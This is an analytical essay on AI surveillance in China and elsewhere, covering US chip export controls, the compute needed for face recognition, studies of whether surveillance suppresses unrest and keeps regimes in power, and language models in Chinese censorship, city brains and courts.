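The United States has tried to restrict this trade in two ways. The older one is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with specified goods. In August 2018 the department restricted exports to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned military contractor behind the IJOP, and to the company that developed the IJOP's app. Human Rights Watch notes that the stated reason then was a risk to US national security.

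In October 2019 the department began to cite repression in Xinjiang. The companies it added that month included Hikvision, which makes cameras, and SenseTime and Megvii, which make face-recognition software. Human Rights Watch found that Hikvision had won a contract in 2017 to supply equipment for the IJOP, and that the IJOP app used Megvii's Face++ software to check people's faces against their identity photos.

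By December 2020, the department had listed 48 Chinese companies and government bodies on these grounds, according to a letter in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Xinjiang* (2020). The department's reasons, quoted in the letter, include "high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. The commission's chairs sent the letter to Nvidia's chief executive after the New York Times report and asked whether he had known who was buying his chips. They sent a similar letter to Intel.

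Restricting sales to listed buyers works only if the seller knows who the real buyer is. In 2019 the United States put the police in Kizilsu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang, on its list of restricted buyers for their part in surveillance. In April 2020 the police bought a computing platform anyway, and its servers ran on Intel chips. Mozur and Clark don't establish how the chips got there, but they point out that customers can buy through resellers in other countries or buy chips that American companies make abroad.

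The second approach restricts the chips themselves. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, whoever the buyer is. The Commerce Department justified the rule chiefly by the chips' military uses, but also by China's use of AI to monitor and track its citizens. The rule's main measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 (312 × 16) and its V100 scores 2,000 (125 × 16).

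The chips in Xinjiang's best-known surveillance computer would therefore have fallen below the export controls' performance threshold, which the US government later justified partly by surveillance. Sugon still couldn't have bought them freely, because it was on the Entity List, but a company with no record of helping the police could have. A threshold that targets frontier models and military supercomputers is too high to cover much of the equipment used for facial recognition.

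The controls may still have prevented an upgrade. The Urumqi machine ranked 135th on the TOP500 list in November 2019 and 467th in November 2023, and the list shows no successor. Sugon may have been unable to get better chips, or the operators may have bought computers that they didn't submit to the ranking. The machine's rank fell because other computers were faster, so it could still analyse as much video in 2023 as in 2019 if somebody kept it running.

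### A school with gaming cards

The hardware in more recent contracts can be ordinary. For *Hardwired Repression*, a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) reviewed about 420,000 projects that authorities in Xinjiang had approved and looked for those that mentioned data centres. One was a "smart campus" for the Yanqi Vocational Technical School. The school belongs to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that runs cities, farms and companies in the region and is under US sanctions. Critics describe vocational schools in Xinjiang as sites of indoctrination and forced assimilation.

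The October 2024 contract was worth 796,900 yuan, or about $113,000. It specified 15 Hikvision face-recognition terminals, five for the cafeteria and ten for building entrances. Each terminal could store 50,000 faces and identify a person in under 0.2 seconds. If a student broke curfew or entered a building without permission, the system would send an alert with the student's photo and personal details. Ten desktop computers would do the face-recognition processing.

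The contract called for the desktops to have either an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4060 Ti or an AMD Radeon RX 7600 XT graphics card. Both are gaming cards, and neither is powerful enough to fall under the export controls. The limit is not far above them, since Nvidia's RTX 4090, a more powerful gaming card, is restricted. But a rule strict enough to keep such equipment out of Xinjiang would have to cover a large part of the ordinary computer market.

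Kondi's statement that the monitoring at Yanqi relies on American chips goes a little further than the evidence. According to the report's endnotes, the cards were options and no public source confirms the project's status. A third card in the contract was for a video-editing machine, which may have had nothing to do with surveillance. Kondi also warns against inferring wider patterns from the report's case studies. Still, Mozur and Clark had found police in the same county buying a surveillance system with lower-end Intel chips in 2019, so the school's order had some precedent.

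In its summary of the report, C4ADS (2026) calls the exemption of these chips a "critical gap" in the controls. Kondi recommends compulsory checks on where exported technology ends up, rather than a lower threshold. The report also recommends adding the state telecoms company China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries to the Entity List. The Xinjiang subsidiary operates at least four data centres in the region. Existing US sanctions on the parent stop Americans from trading its shares and bar it from government contracts, but they don't stop American companies from selling hardware to the subsidiary.

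The Chinese authorities might respond to tighter rules by buying Chinese equipment. Kondi found a growing preference for domestic brands such as Huawei and Inspur in project documents. Some documents required these brands, while others required compatibility with Intel or Nvidia products. In 2020, Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told Mozur and Clark that China's dependence on American chips was helping the world push back for the time being, but she feared this dependence would end within a few years.

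Restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, but the documented purchases are small and mostly have no clear link to policing. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, from July 2026, found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. The example closest to surveillance is a face-recognition server for classrooms at Minzu University, which specialises in educating ethnic minorities. C4ADS doesn't say which chips the server contains.

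### The plan for 115,000 chips

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in western China, though US rules then barred their sale there. According to The Decoder, the plans covered 39 data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* puts around 80,500 of the planned chips, 70% of the total, at a single government-backed complex in Yiwu, a county in the Gobi Desert.

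Nobody has shown that the companies got the chips. Bloomberg worked from investment approvals, tenders and company filings, and the project documents did not identify the chips' source. US officials doubted that China could obtain so many, as RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports, and Nvidia argued that smuggled chips were a poor basis for a data centre. Local governments were offering free electricity and subsidies, which gave companies a reason to announce impressive projects before they had any hardware.

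Evidence of what has been running since then is thin and comes from the Chinese state. Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) describes a room in the Xinjiang city of Hami with hundreds of servers. If each server has eight GPUs, the room would hold a few thousand chips. Xinhua doesn't identify them, but says that Huawei and other Chinese AI chips are in use "at scale" across the northwest. It also quotes a local official who complains that Hami has the machines but lacks trained staff.

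The known customers are commercial. The Chinese energy company Nyocor planned to start with 250 servers, holding about 2,000 chips, and lease them to Infinigence AI, which rents out computing power. The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* says AI startups such as DeepSeek were expected to use the completed centres to train language models. Cheap power and land are enough to explain the location without a policing motive. Kondi thinks remote data centres in the region would also suit training predictive policing systems. This is plausible, but the plans Bloomberg reported are not evidence of it.

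The number is also far too large for the surveillance that Xinjiang is known for. If all 115,000 chips were H100s, they would have nearly 2,000 times the processing power of the Urumqi machine, so they shouldn't all be counted as surveillance equipment. But the police would need very few of them to have much more processing power than they had in 2019, so the fact that the main customers are commercial is not reassuring.

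### How much compute recognition takes

Face recognition needs little compute. A neural network turns each photo into a list of numbers, so that two photos of the same person give similar lists. The system stores these lists and compares each new face with them. If each list has 512 numbers, a common choice, comparing one face with the 50,000 on a school terminal takes about 50 million operations (50,000 × 512 multiplications and as many additions). A gaming card can do trillions of operations per second.

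Searching even the 100 million photos at Urumqi would take only about 100 billion operations, roughly a hundredth of what one P100 chip can do in a second. The stored lists would fill around 200 gigabytes, so the system would need a dozen or so of those chips to keep everything in fast memory, and the centre probably had 480. The claim about searching 100 million photos in a second is therefore believable even for a fairly modest machine.

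Live video is more demanding because the network has to process new images constantly. If the whole 2018 machine was analysing the 1,000 feeds, each chip handled about two. At that rate, all 10,000 connected feeds would have required 4,800 P100s. An H100 is about 50 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so around 100 H100s could do the same work today. The true number might be several times higher, since decoding the video and moving the data also take time, or lower if the Urumqi machine spent much of its time on other tasks.

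Either way it is tiny compared with the roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's estimates imply for China as a whole. Some of the work doesn't need a data centre, because a camera or door terminal that recognises faces itself can send the police a name instead of a video. *Takeaways from AP's investigation into how US tech companies enabled China's digital police state* reports that Intel and Nvidia helped China's three largest surveillance companies add AI to their camera systems.

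The order of events also suggests that the most advanced chips were not essential to the repression. The crackdown began in late 2016. When the Urumqi machine first entered the world ranking in November 2018, the camps already held a large share of the people they would ever hold, and the V100s arrived only in 2019. American technology helped with identification and record-keeping from early on, so a complete embargo on chips, servers and software might have made the campaign slower or clumsier, but denying China only the most advanced chips would probably have changed little.

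This is a serious problem for the argument about the compute gap when it comes to recognising people and vehicles. China could fall ten times further behind the United States and still have enough chips to recognise faces and number plates wherever it has suitable cameras. We can learn much less from Xinjiang about systems that would listen to conversations or work out what people are planning. Under the IJOP, officials with questionnaires did most of that work, and automating it would take language models, including ones that understand Uyghur.

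## Whether AI surveillance keeps governments in power

A government can repress people harshly without becoming more secure, so the cameras and camps in Xinjiang don't show whether surveillance keeps rulers in power. More direct evidence comes from studies that compare Chinese localities that had surveillance systems with those that hadn't installed them yet, and from studies that compare whole countries. The studies within China are more convincing, but they measure protests and arrests rather than the survival of a regime.

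### Face recognition and local unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied whether Chinese police buy face recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They used GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports, to identify 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They then searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 firms that make face-recognition AI, and found 28,023 purchases by the police and other security bodies. In one, police in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. They matched unrest to purchases by quarter and by prefecture, an administrative area between a county and a province.

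Police bought more face-recognition AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the average), purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher, or roughly 0.7 of a contract compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and fell back later, so the police seem to have been reacting to it rather than expecting it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

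This correlation could have another cause. A booming city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. Beraja and colleagues controlled for local income, population and government revenue. To isolate unrest that had nothing to do with police budgets, they also used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in one city join in, but it probably has no other effect on what the police buy three months later. A statistical procedure picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combinations of them, and whether there was unrest elsewhere that day. The researchers then used only the unrest that these predicted.

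The estimated effect on purchases rose from 0.2 to nearly 0.4, but the procedure divides the data at random, and the published figure comes from a single division. Across 100 divisions, the median was 0.24, still slightly above the simple estimate.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduce unrest. Police buy the most AI where they have the most trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether the same weather produces less unrest where the police already own more AI. In simplified form, their model is:

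unrest = a × AI stock + b × weather + c × (AI stock × weather)

"Weather" measures how favourable conditions are to unrest, and all quantities are in standard deviations. In the basic version, b is 0.92 and c is −0.23. Weather that is one standard deviation more favourable to unrest adds 0.92 standard deviations of unrest where the police have an average stock of AI, and 0.69, a quarter less, where their stock is one standard deviation larger.

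The standard errors imply a 95% range for the reduction from almost nothing to about half, and adding all the controls changes this only a little. The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size.

AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that the result simply reflects well-run local governments, which might buy more technology of every kind and also have fewer protests. The result also held after taking police hiring into account.

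Cameras without face recognition did not reduce unrest, but cameras with it cut the effect of the weather on unrest by more than half. This suggests that identifying people matters more than visibly watching them. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, similarly distinguishes visible cameras, which make people restrain themselves or move elsewhere, from systems that let the police identify people and intervene. It attributes the field's inconsistent findings partly to researchers treating the two as the same.

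Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and gave a larger share of recruits desk jobs rather than patrols. This is some of the only statistical evidence that AI reduces a government's need for enforcers, and much of the argument that AI could make dictatorship permanent depends on that claim. But AI was far from replacing enforcers, because the departments still needed people to analyse the software's output and, presumably, to make the arrests.

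### From local protests to the regime

The 25% figure measures how much weaker the response to the weather is, not how much unrest falls overall. In average weather, one standard deviation more AI reduces unrest by an estimated 0.008 standard deviations, or about 0.15 events a quarter in prefectures that average 2.4. This probably understates what the police gain, because they buy AI where they have had unrest, but the study's method cannot reliably estimate the overall reduction.

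Concluding that AI helps the regime survive, and not only that it reduces unrest, is a much larger step. Every prefecture in the data belongs to the same regime, which did not fall, so the data can't be used to estimate how AI changes the chance that it will. Beraja and colleagues write that AI "entrenches the regime", but their evidence is a reduction in local unrest, which falls far short of leaving the regime with nothing to fear. They also say they don't believe China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

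The unrest measured is also mostly the kind that governments survive, including demands for material aid and threats of boycotts. The method relies on unrest that depends on the weather, and people who stay at home because of a thunderstorm are probably not motivated enough to try to overthrow the government. The police might be better or worse at stopping people with stronger motives.

Fewer protests may even harm the rulers. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that reports of local unrest help the central government because they reveal problems that local officials would rather hide. If a prefecture uses AI to prevent protests, Beijing could know less about how angry people are.

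*AI-tocracy* also found that firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, an increase of 49%. Some of this software was for commercial customers, and the firms also became more likely to export. Repression therefore helps to pay for better AI, which could then make repression more effective. But Beraja and colleagues suggest that the firms benefit from government data and revenue, neither of which export controls on chips can take away. The study measures contracts rather than computing power, so it can't show whether police with faster chips would have prevented more unrest.

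### Databases, cameras and political prisoners

Earlier technology also changed how Chinese governments treat their opponents. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, describes a ruler who cannot tell which citizens are radicals, or determined opponents, and so has to keep the whole population content with welfare and public services to stop moderates from joining them. If surveillance identifies the radicals, he can arrest them, which is cheaper, and spend less on everyone else.

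Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. Its first phase connected population databases to internet monitoring and to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist of petitioners booked a ticket to the provincial capital or Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them. Checking bookings against a list over a network takes very little processing power.

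About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005, and 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, so that permanent differences between them cancel out. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 11.6% more in counties that had the system early. A second method, which allows for the possibility that places already spending heavily on repression installed the system first, gives an increase of 3.6%. Xu treats these figures as upper and lower limits on the effect.

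The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012, and the police later connected some of them to face recognition. The pilot counties later had about 0.1 more recorded political prisoners each per year than other counties. The average for all counties is 0.13, so Xu describes this as nearly a doubling. The result doesn't depend on Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where political arrests are most common. The increase comes to about 60 prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, although the records, compiled by human rights groups, surely miss many cases.

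Counties with the first-phase system also increased welfare and agricultural spending more slowly than other counties. Xu calculates that the shortfall in social spending was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, which suggests that local governments did more than shift money within a fixed budget. The evidence from the camera pilots is mixed, with pilot counties falling behind in hospital beds and crop production but not in welfare centres or school enrolment. Falling crop production might mean that officials gave farmers less support, as Xu supposes, or that the pilot counties were urbanising more quickly.

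More arrests show that a state is repressing more, but not that it is safer. Xu doesn't measure whether protests declined. The difference in political prisoners between pilot and other counties had disappeared by 2017, and Xu offers two possible reasons: the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or people may have learned to hide. The pilots were also meant as a demonstration for the rest of the country, so other counties may have caught up. If the police had arrested most of the dissidents, surveillance had worked, but if people had learned to hide, its effect lasted only a few years.

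Xu suggests that digital surveillance may also make a military coup less likely. If the police stop protests before they start, the ruler needs soldiers less often and can give the generals less power. This is plausible, but Xu offers it as a suggestion for future research rather than a finding.

### Comparing whole countries

Comparisons between countries address survival more directly. The political scientists Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright found in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* that autocracies which rely more on digital repression face a lower risk of protest. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, an essay that draws on data about mass protests, makes the stronger claim that digital autocracies are "far more durable" than their less technologically advanced peers.

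*Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action*, a report from the United States Institute of Peace, gives a reason why fewer protests could make a regime more durable. Protesters often win by persuading some of the ruler's supporters to change sides, and they lose that chance if the police arrest the organisers before a crowd forms.

But it is difficult to tell from cross-country comparisons whether the technology keeps governments in power. Rich states with competent officials can afford better surveillance and would probably last longer than others even without it. A regime that survives also has more time to buy equipment. Digital repression also includes censorship and internet shutdowns, which don't necessarily involve AI, so a finding about the whole category is weak evidence about face recognition.

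Researchers also have few collapses to study. By the count mentioned earlier, 44 authoritarian regimes fell between 2000 and 2017, or about two and a half a year. AI surveillance has been common for perhaps a decade, so at that rate there are about two dozen cases, in countries that differ in many other ways. Only an enormous effect would stand out clearly. Researchers cannot yet learn much from the data about whether AI makes a regime last twice as long, and they can learn even less about whether it makes one permanent.

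### False alarms and missed threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that better technology will produce the police state that others fear. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and someone must decide how high a score must be before the police act. Lowering that threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, and raising it misses more opponents. They argue that rulers can choose between these errors but cannot avoid them.

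Organisers of resistance are hard to identify partly because there are so few of them. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 10 million people are organisers, and a surveillance system flags 99% of organisers and 1% of everyone else. It flags 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so only about 1% of the people flagged are organisers. The police could choose a stricter threshold, which might flag only 0.1% of the others but also only 70% of the organisers. That would reduce the false alarms to about 10,000, but the system would miss 300 organisers.

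A better model could produce fewer false alarms, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic". If the model still caught 99% of organisers but flagged only 0.01% of everyone else, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and half the people on the list would be organisers. How far a model can improve is limited by the available data, which may not distinguish organisers from other people. Someone who makes plans only in person and leaves his phone at home may be impossible for any model to identify. Where the data do contain the difference, a government with more compute might find it more accurately, so the compute gap could matter in those cases.

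The police can also narrow the search by scanning only people they already have some reason to suspect. If they scan 100,000 such people and 500 are organisers, the original system flags 495 organisers and 995 others, so about a third of the people flagged are now organisers. The Golden Shield's blacklists work in roughly this way. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful when the state already has a suspect, and their argument applies mainly to scanning a whole population.

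Even a list that is 99% wrong can frighten people out of joining a movement, because they care about how much joining raises their risk of being flagged. In the first example, an organiser has a 99% chance of ending up on the list and a neighbour who avoids politics has a 1% chance, so avoiding politics is still much safer. The share of flagged people who are organisers matters to the officers who work through the list.

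A regime that is indifferent to innocent victims could detain everyone on the list, about 1% of the city. The Xinjiang authorities went far in this direction, treating even avoidance of the front door as grounds for suspicion. Mass detention is easier when the victims belong to an isolated minority. If each of the 100,000 innocent people has four close relatives, detaining them all gives another 400,000 people a grievance. When the victims come from the majority population, some of those relatives will be soldiers, police officers and party members.

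A less brutal regime, or a more careful one, can check the list before it acts. Suppose that each check correctly keeps 90% of the organisers and wrongly keeps 5% of the others:

| Stage | Organisers on the list | Others on the list | Share who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| After one check | 891 | about 5,000 | 15% |
| After two checks | 802 | about 250 | 76% |

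The police lose about a fifth of the organisers but get rid of nearly all the false alarms. If the first check takes an hour per person, it would occupy about 50 officers for a year, which is very few for a city of this size. But checking a new list of the same length every day would occupy more than 12,000 officers permanently. Whether false alarms overwhelm the police therefore depends heavily on how often the system generates new ones and whether software such as language models can do the first check.

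These calculations assume that the checks make different mistakes. A man who often visits his cousin, an organiser, may look suspicious in his phone records, on camera and in his messages, so three checks could all wrongly keep him on the list. Officers may also fail to check properly. Sania and colleagues say that weak compliance by users nullifies human oversight of such systems. An officer has little reason to look closely if his superiors will punish him for releasing an organiser but not for detaining an innocent person.

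Anastasopoulos and Lian make two further arguments that don't depend on rare events. First, people change their behaviour once they know what the police look for, so a model trained on last year's protests may miss this year's. Second, officials distort the data by hiding unrest if their superiors want stability, or exaggerating threats if their superiors want vigilance. More compute would help with the first problem by allowing more frequent retraining, but it wouldn't stop officials from distorting the data.

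It is uncertain how much backlash surveillance causes. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two survey experiments with over 2,000 respondents, in which Chinese citizens supported digital surveillance less when they knew that the state intended to use it for monitoring and repression. But people who report less support in a survey may still not protest. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that surveillance makes people more compliant in everyday life, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reconsider the risk of disobeying. If so, a government would have to keep making arrests to maintain the fear.

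### The protests of November 2022

Anastasopoulos and Lian think rulers respond to these errors by swinging between extremes, which they call "threshold whiplash". Officials tighten control at sensitive moments and catch too many people. When this provokes anger, the central government abruptly loosens control and repairs the damage. Their main example is the end of China's "zero covid" policy.

During the pandemic, a phone app in China gave each resident a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they could travel or even leave home. Some people had to quarantine because of their codes, without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, when depositors in Henan province were trying to recover their money from failing rural banks, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. This deliberate misuse reduced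 the system's credibility as a public health measure.

In October 2022 a protester hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge that attacked the country's "dictator". In November people in many cities demonstrated against covid lockdowns, and some made political demands. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of covid rules since the pandemic began.

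Surveillance failed to prevent these protests, even though the state was restricting people's movements more tightly than usual. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain that the system was good at identifying individuals but handled a mass response to shared frustration poorly. Xu's theory has a similar gap. Arresting radicals prevents an uprising only if moderates need radicals to organise it, and in November 2022 the lockdowns had given millions of people the same grievance at once.

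The protests are consistent with *AI-tocracy*. A system that weakens the effect of the weather on unrest by a quarter still leaves plenty of unrest, and the study's data end before the protests. The protests are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI will let a government crush all opposition before it appears, though a defender of that idea could answer that police in 2022 lacked today's AI.

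The police were more successful afterwards. The authorities detained or pressured some of the participants, and suppressed public discussion and commemoration of the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian do not establish which tools the police used to find people. But a demonstration gives police a limited group of people who have done something specific, which a scan of the whole population does not. Cameras can record their faces, and the Golden Shield can connect internet addresses to named residents. Being able to punish participants later may also have made it safer for the government to give way over covid, since the concession was less likely to encourage another protest.

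The episode is weaker evidence of threshold whiplash than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest. The government relaxed its health rules but not its political surveillance, and, as they acknowledge, it tightened political control at the same time. The government was also under economic and administrative strain, so the protests may have hastened a decision it would have made anyway.

Iran is a harder test because the protests there threatened the regime itself. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the authorities installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code, but many women continued to defy it. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The cameras did not stop the protests, and the regime survived by shooting protesters, relying partly on foreign militias. The death toll may have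 exceeded 30,000.

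## Language models in Chinese censorship and policing

In 2022 Chinese police could use cameras and phone records to work out who had been at a protest, but they had much weaker tools for following what millions of people in lockdown were saying to one another. Language models could change that because they can sort messages by meaning. Speech-recognition software turns phone calls into text, and vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as words, describe photos and video frames. A language model then checks the resulting text against written instructions. To look for something new, such as anger about a failed bank, an official can rewrite the instructions, whereas older software would have needed thousands of labelled examples.

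The fullest survey of how China uses these models is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the work. Ryan and colleagues tested models on politically sensitive pictures, collected procurement documents and official announcements, and read more than 100 job advertisements for censors. They warn that Chinese officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do, and say they did not check these claims in detail. Evidence that an agency planned, bought or tested a system therefore does not establish that it uses the system routinely.

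### How Chinese models treat political images

China's rules require AI developers to censor their own models. Under a national standard from 2025, a developer must test its model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on forbidden subjects and fewer than 5% of those on permitted ones. The questions to refuse in a companion test set include one about how to plan a peaceful demonstration. The government says it wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and it counts political stability as part of safety.

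Ryan and colleagues tested how this affects the way models describe pictures. They assembled 200 images, of which 160 covered 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and 40 were controls. They asked four Chinese and two American models to describe each image and explain its significance, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and ran every test three times. They also ran two of the Chinese models through two hosting companies.

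Alibaba's Qwen3 VL model answered fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images on the company's own international cloud service. On an American company's servers, the same model answered 98% of them in English, 80% in the simplified script of mainland China and 65% in the traditional script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Alibaba's service typically returned error messages about inappropriate content, so a separate filter was probably checking the prompts and answers. On the American servers, the model itself wrote the refusals, which suggests that its developers had trained it to refuse.

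This is evidence of routine censorship rather than of police surveillance. But a filter has to recognise a protest before it can block a picture of one, and its operator could pass the same result to the police. Alibaba's service also rejected 15% of the prompts in a control group made up mostly of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches. A censor can tolerate such mistakes because wrongly blocking a picture does him almost no harm. For the police, each false alarm takes up an officer's time, so a model that is good enough for censorship may still be too inaccurate to find people organising a protest.

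### Censors and their software

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, which has created a market for censorship software. The search company Baidu sells a system that estimates how likely each post, picture or video is to break the rules. The software blocks the clearest cases and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers, whose decisions Baidu uses to retrain it. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, sells similar tools that can also check workplace group chats and give users risk scores. Tencent routinely uses its tools on WeChat too. The information about how well both companies' products work comes from the companies themselves. Baidu also says it has cooperated with the police in more than 100 criminal cases. The tools it uses for this focus on fraud and cybercrime, but the police could use the same arrangement to pursue critics.

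A dataset that leaked in 2025 shows how developers prepare a language model for censorship. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), it contains 133,000 pieces of content, along with prompts that instruct a model on how to classify and rank sensitive material. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* gives examples, including a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against police officers who were extorting money from entrepreneurs. A keyword filter would struggle with these posts because the same words appear in harmless ones. The leak is good evidence that somebody was building such a system, but it can't show how accurate the system was or how widely it was used.

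People still make the difficult decisions. In the job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues read, employers ask for "political acumen" and a strong sense of what is newsworthy, because reviewers must handle satire, coded language and sudden changes in the party line. Chinese engineers have compared the work to Whac-a-Mole, since users keep inventing euphemisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also finds that AI does the first scan while people judge the ambiguous cases. It cites an analysis of leaked materials by the research group InterSecLab, which found AI at several layers of the censorship technology that China exports.

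Companies still need human reviewers, which is evidence against the claim that AI already lets a dictatorship do without human enforcers. But the job advertisements show only that companies are still hiring, not how many posts each reviewer handles, and that number may be rising fast. Reviewers are also cheap, with most jobs paying between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month ($420 to $840), so companies may keep them on even where software could do most of the work. Ryan and colleagues expect companies to depend on reviewers less as the technology improves.

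A dictator also has more reason to fear other enforcers than reviewers. A general who refuses to fire on a crowd may bring down the government, whereas a company can easily replace a junior reviewer who lets through too many posts that should be blocked. Even fully automating censorship would therefore leave most of a ruler's dependence on other people in place.

### City brains

A city brain is a control centre that combines data from a city's cameras, sensors and public services. The one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, opened in 2018. Small platforms in neighbourhoods and villages send data to larger ones in the townships, which send it on to the district centre. The centre tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish violations. According to press reports, it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras in 2021.

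A 2023 procurement document from Zhangjiang, a township in Pudong, shows how township and district authorities work together. The township wanted a platform that would take in 2,300 video sources and data from home security equipment, door sensors and water-quality monitors. Image-recognition software would look for illegally parked cars and crowds, and set off an alarm that the township could send up to the district centre. The document doesn't specify what sort of crowd should trigger an alarm. Baidu won the contract, but this is evidence only that the platform was purchased. The district centre is in routine use, and a Shanghai news outlet reported in 2019 that it shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police.

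None of this requires a language model. In 2020, the Ministry of Public Security's newspaper reported that a city brain in Hangzhou had recognised a fugitive on the street and that police had arrested him within 17 minutes. The main advantage of a city brain is that it puts several departments' data in one place and connects them to people who can respond. That may help with the failure to share data that Steven Feldstein observed in security agencies.

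Chinese cities began adding language models to their city brains in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model. In February, Hangzhou announced that its city brain had integrated R1 to help process data, and many police bureaus made similar announcements. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said their DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. These announcements are better evidence of trials than of routine use. Ryan and colleagues judge that generative AI is still at a fairly early stage in city brains, and Pudong has not announced how it uses language models, if it does. *DeepSeek*, an analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, says some of the local experiments may be "more symbolic than substantive".

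National targets give officials a reason to announce such projects whether or not they work. The central government promised an "AI+" initiative in 2024 and launched it in August 2025. It calls for more than 70% of key areas of the economy and government to use new AI devices and software by 2027. The government says the initiative will raise productivity and create a "new landscape of social governance" under the party's leadership. Zhangjiang's procurement document promises a "kind" form of law enforcement, because software would deal with parking offences without a confrontation in the street.

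This account is at least partly true, since much of what a city brain does is ordinary municipal work that residents probably want done. But police can use the same cameras and software to watch for protests, so a city that buys them to manage traffic also gets much of what its police need.

### Courts and prisons

In 2022 China's highest court told all courts to develop a competent AI system by 2025 and stressed that AI would assist judges and never make rulings. Officials present the policy as a way to make justice fairer and more efficient in a country with too few trained legal staff and a history of large case backlogs.

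The best-documented example is Shanghai's 206 System, which the voice-recognition company iFlyTek built and the city launched in 2019. It combines data from the police, prosecutors and courts, reviews the evidence, and advises whether to arrest a suspect. Two academics with inside access found that decisions about arrest, bail and home surveillance drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not fully explain how it worked. The system was in routine use, but the academics' data cover only 2018 to 2021, before the current generation of language models.

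Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025. Their system recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case that the system recommends prosecuting has to explain why and send an approval form to a senior official.

AI could help entrench a dictatorship by making human enforcers more obedient without replacing them, and it wouldn't have to be very capable to do so. Advocates of the entrenchment argument mostly overlook this possibility and usually imagine AI replacing officials who might refuse orders. In Shanghai the officials remain, but they can no longer be lenient without anyone noticing. A prosecutor who might once have quietly dropped the case against a protester would have to give reasons in writing.

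So far the effect on verdicts is probably small, since Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. The main benefit to the state may be speed. A similar system in Anhui province, which handles theft, injury and driving cases, reportedly cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50% to 70%.

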